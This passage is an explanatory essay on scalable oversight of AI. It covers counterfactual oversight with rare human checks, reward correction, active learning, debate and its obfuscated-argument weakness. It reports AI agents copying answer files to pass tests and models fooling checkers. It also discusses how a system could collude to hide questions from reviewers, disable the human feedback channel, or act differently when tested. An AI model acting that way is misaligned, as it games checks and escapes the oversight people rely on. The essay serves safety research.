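With small queries, a person would still answer questions, but very simple ones. The system might ask whether two sentences describe the same railway line, rather than whether a transport plan is sound. If every hard question broke down into pieces like that, a limited set of human answers might prepare the system for almost any situation. To remove the person entirely, someone would have to write an explicit algorithm for H's role, as Christiano and his co-authors did for their puzzles. Amplification would then turn a sound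 but impossibly slow procedure into a fast model.

Either outcome would address a competitive problem that another participant raised. A system that hasn't learned enough from people before it goes into use will need more human feedback when it meets unfamiliar situations. That feedback may be far slower than the AI's own thinking, so the developer must either wait and fall behind or carry on without it. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He pointed out that any machine-learning system may need new data, but an unaligned one can get it directly from the world.

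The other participant doubted that an overseer restricted to small pieces of information could learn to understand people and notice ambiguous requests, unless its training amounted to following a hand-written algorithm. Christiano accepted that a small core of reasoning couldn't do this reliably at first. He hoped that amplification would make it better at this without leading it to pursue harmful ends.

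His estimate is an informed guess, and it makes the large assumption that amplification works. Someone who gives amplification a 40% chance of working would get an overall chance of just over 20%. The experiment in which a deception-detection task's purpose was lost when the task was split up is also some evidence against the small-query version. Christiano wanted to find out whether amplification works before worrying about removing the person.

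### What would certify the replacement

Suppose a developer has an AI that seems able to do H's job. The obvious test is to compare its decisions with people's on a random sample. If the two agree about 80% of the time, it takes around 6,100 comparisons to measure the agreement rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If each comparison takes an hour of human work at $100 an hour, the test would cost about $600,000, whether the AI went on to make a million decisions or a billion. The human cost would be additive, as Christiano hoped.

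Agreement with people can be a misleading measure of a reward model, though. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels produced with different instructions. One predicted people's preferences correctly 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, but people preferred the summaries from the model trained with the less accurate one 59% of the time. They concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train with it and have people evaluate the result. Their evaluations used about 18,000 human ratings.

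An AI judge may also do well only on the examples its developers used to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge's agreement on a small tuning set substantially overstated its agreement in general. Developers therefore need fresh human judgements for the final test, and more whenever they change the judge or use it for a new kind of work.

Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that the AI makes a dangerous decision less than once in a million decisions, people would have to check about three million and find none dangerous. At an hour per decision and $100 an hour, that would cost about $300 million. Even then, the result would mean little if the AI could tell when it was being tested.

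Automatic checks can do some of this work. In the same study of AI judges, agents found files containing the expected answers and copied them. The researchers caught the agents because one test case happened to be impossible to pass honestly. A developer could plant such cases at almost no cost, but they would catch only kinds of cheating somebody had thought of.

If another AI certifies the judge, that AI needs to be certified too. If an explicit algorithm replaced H, people might be able to prove that it has certain properties instead of testing it, but they would still have to decide whether those were the right properties to prove.

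So the check needs people, at least with current methods. On tasks that people can judge, they may be needed only for a sample. On the tasks amplification is meant for, a person working alone can't tell whether the AI's decision was right, so the developer would have to compare it with the decisions of people who had AI help. The developer would therefore have to build the human version of amplification, and show that it works, before certifying the automated one.

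## Consulting the human rarely and predicting the rest

If a developer has to pay people to check a sample of decisions anyway, that sample could also be the only human judgement the system gets. Paul Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes such a design. Each time the system needs feedback on an action, it randomly decides whether to consult a person, with a very small probability of doing so (0.001% in his example). A person who is consulted gets the relevant context and gives a judgement. Whether or not it consults someone, the system acts on its own prediction of what the person would say if asked.

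Debates about supervising machines usually cover three arrangements: the machine acts alone, a person tells it what to do, or a person watches and can override it. Christiano offers his design as a fourth. He also calls it counterfactual oversight, because in nearly every case the system follows the answer it predicts a person would give if asked.

One of his examples is a system that buys and sells assets. Suppose it makes ten million decisions a day and a person needs 30 minutes to judge one. Judging them all would take five million hours of work a day, and prices would move while the system waited. At a consultation rate of 0.001%, people judge 100 decisions a day, which takes 50 hours, or the work of seven people. Their answers can arrive long after the trade, so they add no delay. The remaining overhead is collecting enough judgements to train the predictor.

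Because the system does not wait for the overseer's judgements, they can also be better. The overseer can spend hours on a decision that the system made in a minute, and can ask AI assistants as capable as the system itself hundreds of questions. So the overseer can be the slow combination of human and AI that amplification produces. It could also be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a whole democracy.

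He gives two reasons not to stop consulting people entirely. First, people forget how to make judgements if they never have to, although one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs data. A sophisticated predictor could manage with very little because it can use indirect evidence, much as someone who hears a colleague ask for care with some boxes can guess that the colleague would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker predictor may have to consult people regularly, though many similar systems could share the results.

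With a strong predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would have made too. A weak predictor will miss things a person would have caught. To find out which kind a developer has, Christiano suggests recording the context of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding at normal speed came closer to the considered answer. He expects predictors to be good enough by the time AI is broadly as capable as people, since predicting a person never requires superhuman ability. That is less obvious when the person being predicted spent hours on the answer with the help of hundreds of AI queries.

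The overseer's judgement also has to be a good enough training target. Let A be the overseer's score for an action and V the action's real value to people. Christiano argues that a system trained on A loses nothing if, given everything the system knows, the expected A equals the expected V for every action. This condition can hold even if the overseer is wrong about things the system couldn't have known either. But if the trading system can tell that a seller is about to go bankrupt and the overseer's investigation would miss it, the trade with the highest A may not have the highest V. Christiano thinks hours of assisted investigation could plausibly close such gaps, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

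### Correcting a cheap reward

A developer usually has some cheap reward R for every action, such as the money it earned, and can get A only by asking. Christiano's simplest way to combine them is to give the system R every time. In a randomly chosen fraction ε of cases, the developer also consults the overseer and adds

correction = (A − R) / ε

The division by ε makes up for how seldom the correction happens:

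average reward = R + ε × (A − R) / ε = R + (A − R) = A

Suppose an action has a predicted reward of 0.90, the overseer would score it 0.85, and the consultation rate is 5%. The system receives 0.90 in 95 cases out of 100. In the other five, the correction is (0.85 − 0.90) / 0.05 = −1, so the system receives −0.10. The average is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × (−0.10) = 0.85, which equals the overseer's score.

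The price is noise. The correction equals (A − R)/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise, so the average of its square is (A − R)²/ε. Subtracting the square of its average gives

added variance = (A − R)² / ε − (A − R)² = (A − R)² × (1 − ε) / ε

In the example, the variance is 0.0475, so the standard deviation is about 0.22, more than four times the error the correction is meant to fix. Training therefore has to average over many actions. The table shows how many are needed to reduce the noise in the average to 0.01.

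| Typical error of the cheap reward | Consultation rate ε | Added standard deviation per action | Actions needed | Human judgements among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.22 | 475 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 1.6 | 25,000 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.001% | 15.8 | 2,500,000 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.14 | 196 | 4 |

The number of human judgements needed to learn a correction depends on the size of the error and hardly at all on the consultation rate. A system that acts a thousand times as often can consult people a thousandth as often and still learn the same correction from the same number of judgements, so the amount of human judgement could stay roughly fixed while everything else grows. But the table covers only a single average. In real training, a system has to learn separate corrections for many kinds of action, and each kind needs its own judgements.

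The last row of the table shows why a better cheap reward is valuable. Christiano's next step is to replace R with a learned model, A′, that predicts A from everything available, including R. Every action earns A′, and in a fraction ε of cases the system also gets (A − A′)/ε. Developers would train A′ with a quadratic loss, a penalty equal to the square of its error, which pushes its predictions towards the average score that people would give. (They have to compute each correction before A′ learns from the same judgement. Otherwise A′ will already have moved towards A, and the correction will come out too small.)

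Christiano suggests setting ε at about the predictor's typical error. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical correction is then about as large as the whole scale, and both the noise and the human work shrink as the predictor improves. He thinks the amount of feedback needed depends on people's preferences, not on how hard the task is. This is convincing for the trading system, which may need vast experience to trade well but much less to learn which trades people would object to. It is less convincing for a city's transport plan, where telling a good plan from a bad one is a large part of the task.

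Statisticians have since developed the same idea as prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges by taking the judge's average verdict and subtracting the average amount by which it exceeded people's verdicts on a sample that people also labelled. Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 100,000 answers. If it approves 82% of a sample of 500 of them and people approve 76% of the same sample, the estimate drops by 6 points to 74%. The paper proves that this estimate is right on average whatever the sizes of the two samples, though small samples make it noisy.

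Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, used a correction like this in training. To imitate a poor AI judge, they flipped 40% of a set of preference labels at random. They then restored the true labels on a fifth of the examples and trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The trained model beat the starting model 83.9% of the time without the correction, 93.3% with it, and 96.1% when all the labels were true.

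The test was fairly easy, since random flips add noise but no bias. The "true" labels in this task also came from an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But Xia and colleagues' theory supports Christiano's point about prediction error, because it shows that the number of human labels needed falls roughly in proportion as the AI judge and people disagree less often. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar reduction for hand-written reward functions. Learning an additive correction took substantially fewer human preferences than learning a reward from scratch, because fixing the reward at only a few steps can be enough.

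### Sending people the doubtful cases

If a random coin decides when to consult people, they mostly get easy cases. In the fact-checking study, people added more when they judged only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. Hubinger's form of amplification follows the same principle by using M in place of H wherever M is confident. He describes one way to do this in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification).

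The proposal adds a second model, an adversary, which learns to predict how good M's answers will be. H splits a question into two subquestions, and the adversary scores M's likely answer to each. M answers the subquestion with the better score, and H works on the other by the same procedure. H then either answers the original question or asks two more subquestions. A little randomness in the choice lets the procedure explore subquestions that it would otherwise skip. Later, M takes over H's steps too whenever the adversary's score exceeds a set threshold. For the transport plan, M might handle construction costs while H decides how badly the route may serve the outer districts.

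The adversary could also help people find mistakes. If each question splits into two, a tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions. A person who always follows the branch that a perfect adversary marks as worse would reach the error in about ten steps.

This saves human time but gives up some of the protection of a random sample. If M is wrong and both models are confident, the question never reaches a person. Hubinger also warns that, if M and the adversary had goals of their own, they could cooperate to make it arbitrarily unlikely that H ever sees a particular question, a problem he leaves open.

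In the discussion of the proposal, a reader suggested randomly choosing which subquestions a person reviews, with probabilities that depend on the adversary's score. Every question could then keep some chance of review, and Christiano's correction would still work if the developer divided by each question's probability of review. A judgement on a question with a 50% chance of review would count double, and one with a 2% chance would count 50 times. With a hard threshold, some questions have no chance of review, and no weighting can make up for that. The statistics get harder when earlier answers affect which questions people see next. Most work on prediction-powered inference assumes they don't, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, although some recent methods allow it.

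### Disasters that a random sample misses

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is bad and the consultation rate is 0.001%, or 0.00001. Over a billion actions, the system takes 100,000 bad ones and people judge 10,000 actions in all. The expected number of bad actions that they see is

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.00001 = 1

The chance that they see none is about 37%. Tripling the consultation rate would reduce it to 5% and, at $100 for an hour-long judgement, raise the cost from $1 million to $3 million, which a large developer can afford. But people would see the bad action only after the system had taken it, quite possibly along with tens of thousands of others.

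The reward correction doesn't solve this problem. If the predicted reward gives a bad action 1 and the overseer would give it 0, the correction is −1/0.00001, or −100,000. The average over many runs would be right, but in any one run the system gets either no correction or one so large that it overwhelms everything else it has learned. Developers often cap very large training signals to keep training stable, and a cap here would bring back the error the correction was supposed to remove.

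A predictor that generalises well would do better, since it could foresee objections to actions that no person had judged. It is unclear how far such generalisation can be relied on. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training in which a model could earn reward by fooling an automatic checker, and varied the share of the model's existing tricks that an auditor covered. When the share was small, the model was still very likely to cheat at the end of training. As the share rose, cheating fell to almost nothing. The simulation was highly simplified, but it suggests that correcting some kinds of cheating doesn't necessarily remove the others.

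Christiano thinks the need to handle adversarial errors sets the lower limit on how often the human must be consulted. These errors turn up where they do the most damage, as they would if the system were working against its overseer. Ignorance alone would require little consultation, because a system with a good model of the world could in principle predict the result of oversight that never happened, and so would need hardly any data.

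The coin gives some protection against these. The system chooses its action before the flip and can't predict the result, so it can't behave well only when a person is going to look. Its behaviour on the checked actions is fair evidence about the unchecked ones. But if only one action in 100,000 is checked, the system can misbehave with little risk that a given action will be checked. If it takes an irreversible action, such as disabling the channel through which people give their judgements, the correction comes too late. Christiano accepts that counterfactual oversight doesn't fundamentally change this. A flexible system that wanted to remove people from the process would have many opportunities, so developers must make that impossible or, more likely, make sure the system has no motive to try.

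A developer can also search for inputs that would cause a disaster. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes Christiano's idea of training an adversary to find inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and then penalising the model for that behaviour. If one input in 10,000 leads to a bad action, an adversary that finds such inputs half the time raises the rate at which people see them 5,000-fold. Some dangerous situations are hard to construct in training because they lie in a future that nobody can predict in detail. Christiano therefore relaxes the adversary's task so that it doesn't have to produce a complete, concrete input. Hubinger builds this into amplification by having Amp(M) estimate the probability that M would cause a catastrophe, and training M to reduce that estimate as well as to imitate Amp(M). This approach relies far less on luck than random checks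 do, but it works only for dangers that the adversary and the overseer can recognise.

### Keeping the predictor up to date

For some tasks, such as image classification, developers can label a set of examples once and train many models on it. But judgements of a model's own answers go out of date, because the model gives different answers as it learns. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano called this an especially important obstacle to counterfactual oversight and listed three ways to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. Developers can train an evaluator alongside the model, as RLHF does with its reward model. They can use active learning, which means asking people about the cases likely to be most informative. And they can combine the ratings with other data they already have.

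Two experiments from 2026 tested the evaluator and active learning on language models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) focused on the evaluator. It examined the situation Shlegeris considered central, where an expert can judge each output but there are too many to judge them all. Joe Benton was very pessimistic about oversight four months later.

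The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, read proposals for alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert critiqued each piece and scored it out of 100. A grader that was cheaper to run, built from the same model that was being trained, supplied the reward.

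Training went round a loop:

1. The model trains against the cheap grader until the expert's scores start to fall, which is the point of over-optimisation.
2. Training stops, and the expert critiques a fresh batch of the model's work.
3. The researchers use the critiques to bring the grader closer to the expert, and training resumes.

Stopping in time was important, because the researchers found it difficult to undo over-optimisation once it had happened.

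They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. These gains were the benchmark for the methods that use fewer expert judgements. They also trained each model against the proxy grader without updating the grader, and kept the last version of the model before its expert score fell.

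| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories: share of the gap closed | Research plans: share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning, with little data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning, with more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

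For the prompting method, the expert model turned ten graded examples into a rubric for the grader to follow. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. This helped with stories, but for research plans it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Even with stories, nearly all the improvement came from the first update. Most of the expert's judgements were used to choose between graders and watch for over-optimisation, so such a scheme would spend very little human time on teaching the grader.

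Fine-tuning, which adjusts the grader's weights, worked much better. The smallest version used 3,000 expert judgements at the start and 1,500 more at each update. The expert's critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader trained to predict only the scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of every update, even with the largest amount of data. Training on the critiques alone worked as well as training on both. If the same holds for people, an expert who has spent an hour judging a piece of work should write down the reasons, because recording only a score wastes most of that hour.

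The experiment also supports Christiano's claim that feedback goes out of date. The researchers retrained the story writer from scratch with graders from different stages of the loop. Training with graders from the second and third rounds closed the whole gap, but training with the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not.

Ye and Benton found that two ways of selecting the expert's cases did not produce a better grader than random selection. One picked the outputs on which the grader's own scores varied most, and the other picked those on which it disagreed most with the expert. The researchers tested this only for the prompting method, where the grader learns from a handful of examples drawn from a pool of about 100. They also ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data can differ noticeably.

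### Choosing which answers to compare

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a large benefit from active learning. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between pairs of answers. For the baseline, they collected all the choices on the untrained model's answers, fitted a reward model to them, then trained the language model against it. Their own method updated both models after every 64 choices, so the feedback always concerned recent answers.

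The method also chose which pairs of answers to compare. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, giving 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which answer in a pair would win, and the method chose the pair on which their predictions varied most. One prompt was to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have taught the model nothing, so the method chose "positive" and "Neutral." instead.

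Earlier methods that update continuously tend to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. Their method then needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the baseline's performance with 200,000.

They also predict a thousandfold saving, with a million choices under the new method matching a billion under the baseline. They get this figure by extending two fitted curves. The experiment stopped at about 200,000 choices, so the prediction extends to five times the amount of data collected for the new method and 5,000 times the amount for the baseline. The prediction may be right, but only the tenfold saving was measured. The paper also omits some details needed to reproduce the experiment.

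The different results on selection don't necessarily conflict. Asghari and colleagues chose among 120 pairs thousands of times, guided by networks that kept learning where the reward model was uncertain. Picking ten examples for a prompt leaves much less room for selection to help.

No people gave feedback in either experiment. Ye and Benton used Claude models as the expert. The DeepMind team simulated human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and used the same simulator to judge the finished models. Real raters get tired, disagree with one another and change their minds. A simulator built from one fixed model is probably easier to learn from, so the savings could be smaller with real people.

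The consultation rates were also far above 0.001%. The Claude experiments used between 2% and a third as many judgements as having the expert judge every output. In the DeepMind method, the simulated human judged roughly one in 16 of the model's answers. The absolute numbers are closer to what Christiano had in mind, since a rate of 0.001% over a billion actions gives 10,000 judgements, about as many as these experiments used. None of these experiments tested whether so few judgements can guide a system through a billion actions.

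Using fewer judgements can also make training slower. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices take 313 rounds, each dependent on the one before, while the baseline needs only one round of human feedback. A simulator answers almost immediately, but if people took an hour to return each batch, waiting would add 13 days to the run. If they took a day, it would add more than ten months. Larger batches would shorten the wait but make the feedback less up to date. At $100 for an hour-long judgement, cutting 200,000 judgements to 20,000 would save $18 million, but a developer in a close race might pay more than that to avoid a ten-month delay.

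## Making one human judgement cover more work

Asking people for only a few judgements does not help much if each one is too hard for one person to make. A developer can also save human time by having a person judge one small part of the work and counting that judgement for the whole.

### What a full tree of questions costs

Suppose a question splits into five parts, each part splits into five more, and so on for six levels. The lowest level then has 5⁶ = 15,625 parts, and the number of questions in the whole tree is

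1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531

If people spent six minutes on each judgement, one answer would take about 1,950 hours, or nearly a year of one person's work. That would cost about $195,000 at $100 an hour, and 10,000 such answers for a training run would cost almost $2 billion.

Distillation avoids building the tree because the model M learned in earlier rounds to answer the five parts of the top question by itself. The person handles one question instead of 19,531, and that one question takes six minutes and costs $10.

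This reduces reliability, because nobody checks the lower levels when the answer is produced. If M learned a mistake about small questions, the mistake will have spread to the larger questions that depend on them. How much this matters depends on how the parts combine. Suppose M makes a fresh error on one question in 10,000, and a single error anywhere spoils the final answer. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.9999 to the power 19,531, or about 14%. With one error in 100,000 questions, it is 82%.

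If the answer at each level depends only on what most of the five parts show, M doesn't need to be nearly as accurate. Even if M gets one question in 100 wrong, at least three of the five parts would be wrong only about once in 100,000 times, so the final answer would still be right about 99% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic when the same model makes all of them.

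### How debate narrows a question

Debate also uses a tree, but the person sees only one branch of it. The first AI gives an answer and five claims that together support it. The second AI, which earns its reward by defeating the answer, picks the claim it thinks is false. The first AI defends that claim with five smaller ones, and the second picks again. After six rounds they have reached one of the 15,625 lowest-level claims, and the person judges only that. (If the second AI objects that five claims don't add up to the conclusion, the person judges that step instead.)

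If the answer is wrong, either every level of the argument contains a false claim or a step between levels fails. An opponent that can always find the fault will win. If everything in the argument is true, the opponent has no fault to find. The first AI should then learn that correct answers earn more reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large software change. The reviewing AI claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coding AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can settle this by looking up the version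 number, without understanding the rest of the code.

If checking the alleged bug takes a person two minutes and a full review takes three hours, debate reduces the human time by a factor of 90. But the person has checked only that bug, so the verdict on the whole change is sound only if the reviewing AI would have reported a more serious bug had there been one.

### One human query for a long computation

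The original 2018 debate proposal showed that, in theory, a judge with limited time could decide extremely complex questions this way. But it assumed that the AIs had unlimited computing power, and the honest one might need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest AI needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with no such limit. These versions are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work required of both the honest AI and the judge.

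One approach is to treat the human as an *oracle*, a black box that anyone can ask yes-or-no questions. The rest of the work is a set of instructions, some of which require asking the oracle. For example, a researcher might want to know whether caffeine helps students learn. An AI searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws in their methods and analyses the others. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that step requires asking the oracle.

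In the simplest version, people would always give the same answer to the same question:

1. The first AI carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including its predictions of what people would say.
2. The second AI points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Real people disagree, so a second version allows their answers to vary. The first AI has to predict how likely a person is to say yes. If it predicts that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study and the second AI objects, the developer asks a group of raters. The first AI wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

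| How people answer | Human queries | Computing needed by the honest side |
|---|---|---|
| The same way every time | A fixed number, however long the work | Grows in proportion to T log T |
| With some variation | Grows in proportion to K² | Grows in proportion to K² × T log T |

T is the number of steps in the work. K measures how sensitive the result is to people's answers. If K is 5 and the chance that a person answers yes shifts by up to one percentage point on every question, the chance of a given final result shifts by less than five percentage points.

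K matters because the first AI could distort many predictions slightly, and a sensitive result would magnify the errors. The raters then have to measure the disputed prediction more precisely. Measuring a 75% share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 70 raters, while measuring it to within one point takes about 7,200. Ten times the precision requires 100 times as many raters, which is where K² comes from. For a task with a million steps, this version saves human work only if K is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

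A fixed number of queries can also be very large. With K = 1, the paper's protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, or $10 million per debate at 50 cents each. Numbers in proofs are often much larger than practice requires, and a developer could presumably accept a less precise check, but the theorem only describes how the cost grows and doesn't guarantee that it starts low.

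After training, the two AIs still debate, but no people are needed. The developer trusts the first AI's answer unless the second points out a flaw. The cost of human judgement is therefore limited to training, though customers would have to pay for the computing power that both AIs use.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two large assumptions: that both AIs can predict human answers very accurately, and that the first AI can write out a complete argument in steps that people could judge. They accept that the assumption about prediction may credit the AIs with too much ability. A panel of 70 raters who share a misconception will also reliably give the wrong answer, and they leave open what happens on questions where people are consistently wrong.

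In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge has to inspect. For a calculation of a million simple logical operations, the judge needs about 23 bits, with 20 to learn which operation the second AI disputes and three to check it. They prove that a similar saving is possible for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters, and the number of bits doesn't measure how long the judge takes. Checking one logical operation takes a moment, whereas deciding whether a medical study has a serious flaw could take a specialist all day.

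### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out the whole argument may be too much work even for an AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 results, points out that an AI may solve a problem in far fewer steps than it needs to explain the solution to people. The post considers a two-level debate as a remedy. Suppose the AI needs 1,000 steps to solve a problem and explaining each one takes another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, the AI first lists its own 1,000 steps and then explains only the one its opponent disputes, so it writes about 2,000.

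The saving depends on the opponent knowing which step to dispute. A dishonest AI can prevent this by building its argument from claims that neither side can check. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both AIs know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest AI claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into five ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest AI knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to find a factor to know which one. So it guesses a range, the dishonest AI divides that range into five, and the honest AI has to guess again.

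In a tree with six levels and one false claim at the bottom, an opponent who guesses at every level has a 1 in 15,625 chance of reaching the false claim. In every other case, the person sees a true claim and rewards the dishonest AI. Checking all 15,625 claims would expose the false one, but debate was used to avoid checking them all.

The judge can't reject every argument in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, because that would also reject the true ones. The honest AI's argument may be just as long and complicated, and its opponent can also insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that flawed arguments of this kind emerged naturally in earlier experiments, and that other methods that split up questions have the same weakness. In amplification, M may answer a subquestion it doesn't understand, and a person who sees only five plausible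 answers can't tell that it did.

### Putting a probability on each claim

Their 2025 paper proposes *prover–estimator debate*, which doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, still splits its answer into claims, and a second AI, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one.

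Suppose that one of five claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim an 80% chance of being true. In a debate with only one round, the prover might choose a claim and bet that 80% is too low. It gains 0.2 if the claim is true and loses 0.8 if it is false, so its average gain is

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The prover has therefore gained nothing by hiding the flaw. An honest prover does better against an estimator that gives low probabilities to true claims. If the estimator gives a true claim only a 30% chance, the prover can choose that claim and gain 0.7 when the person confirms it.

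The full version adds rewards for spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities in successive rounds. The rewards grow each round so the human judgement at the end can outweigh everything before it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero without knowing where the flaw is. The estimator must be able to consult the prover's model and needs more computing power than the prover, but they calculate limits on how much more.

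The method accepts true answers only under certain conditions. One is that the AI really knows the answer to every claim in its argument. Another is *stability*, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on a few claims. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) is the stability parameter. If two-thirds of studies say that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then gives at most a 4% chance that the majority changes. By contrast, a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 1,000 when the debate splits it into those steps. (A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition of stability, after three of its six authors found an error in the main theorem.)

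If a true answer has no stable argument, the estimator can win by assigning low probabilities, and the system then rejects the answer. This protects the developer from being fooled but makes the system less useful. A rival system that accepts unstable arguments might solve problems that this one rejects, so the method may save some human time but perform worse.

The proof also allows the estimator to use a lot of computation. The limit on its computing power includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of claims in each split. For five claims this is 32,768, already more than the 19,531 questions in the full tree. These are calls to an AI, not hours of human work, and a trained estimator might need far fewer. Splitting each claim into two reduces the factor to 64, but the debate would then need 14 levels to cover as many small claims.

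More levels weaken the training signal. An honest prover can count on an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and six levels, that is 1/16,384, while the prover can win or lose up to one point on the last round's bet alone. Each debate requires only one human judgement, but a developer might have to run a very large number of debates to detect such a small advantage, so the total number of judgements could still be high.

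### Checking an argument without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and that a developer may have neither an equal pair nor a truthful model. They instead use a single AI that uses methods from cryptography to prove its result to the judge.

Checking only some of the human answers doesn't always work. If a result depends on thousands of answers and a single wrong one would change it, the judge has to check them all. The approach therefore assumes that the result stays the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. The number of human queries then grows in proportion to one divided by that share.

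Suppose a result stays correct even if 1% of its 15,625 human answers, or 156 of them, are wrong. If the AI has falsified more than that, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false answer, so people can spot-check 300 answers instead of checking all 15,625. The cryptography is still needed to show that the AI asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

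Chen and colleagues argue that a result based on human judgement should still hold if a few judgements are wrong, because people make mistakes. Where it wouldn't, they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three people answer each of the 300 questions, that takes 900 answers instead of 300.

### An experiment with AI judges

All these guarantees are about ideal debaters. Elasky and colleagues tested real models in their 2026 experiment, which added a critic to a weaker judge. But all five judges were also AI models, so the experiment does not directly measure how much human time debate saves.

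The models worked on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge could always see the problem and the proposed solution. In the debate version, the critic first decided whether it agreed with the solution, then argued its view over two rounds.

The researchers scored the judges on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

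| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checked for itself: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
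| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points. Extra computing power alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because adding a second advocate instead of a critic did not clearly help on the programming problems. The two judges that gained nothing also did less of their own checking once they had a critic.

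A tired or hurried person might do the same. The evidence on human judges is not very encouraging either. Elasky and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference. The 2026 experiment also did not train a model on the judges' verdicts, so nobody knows whether the more accurate verdicts would have produced a better model.

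### Experts who can only rule things out

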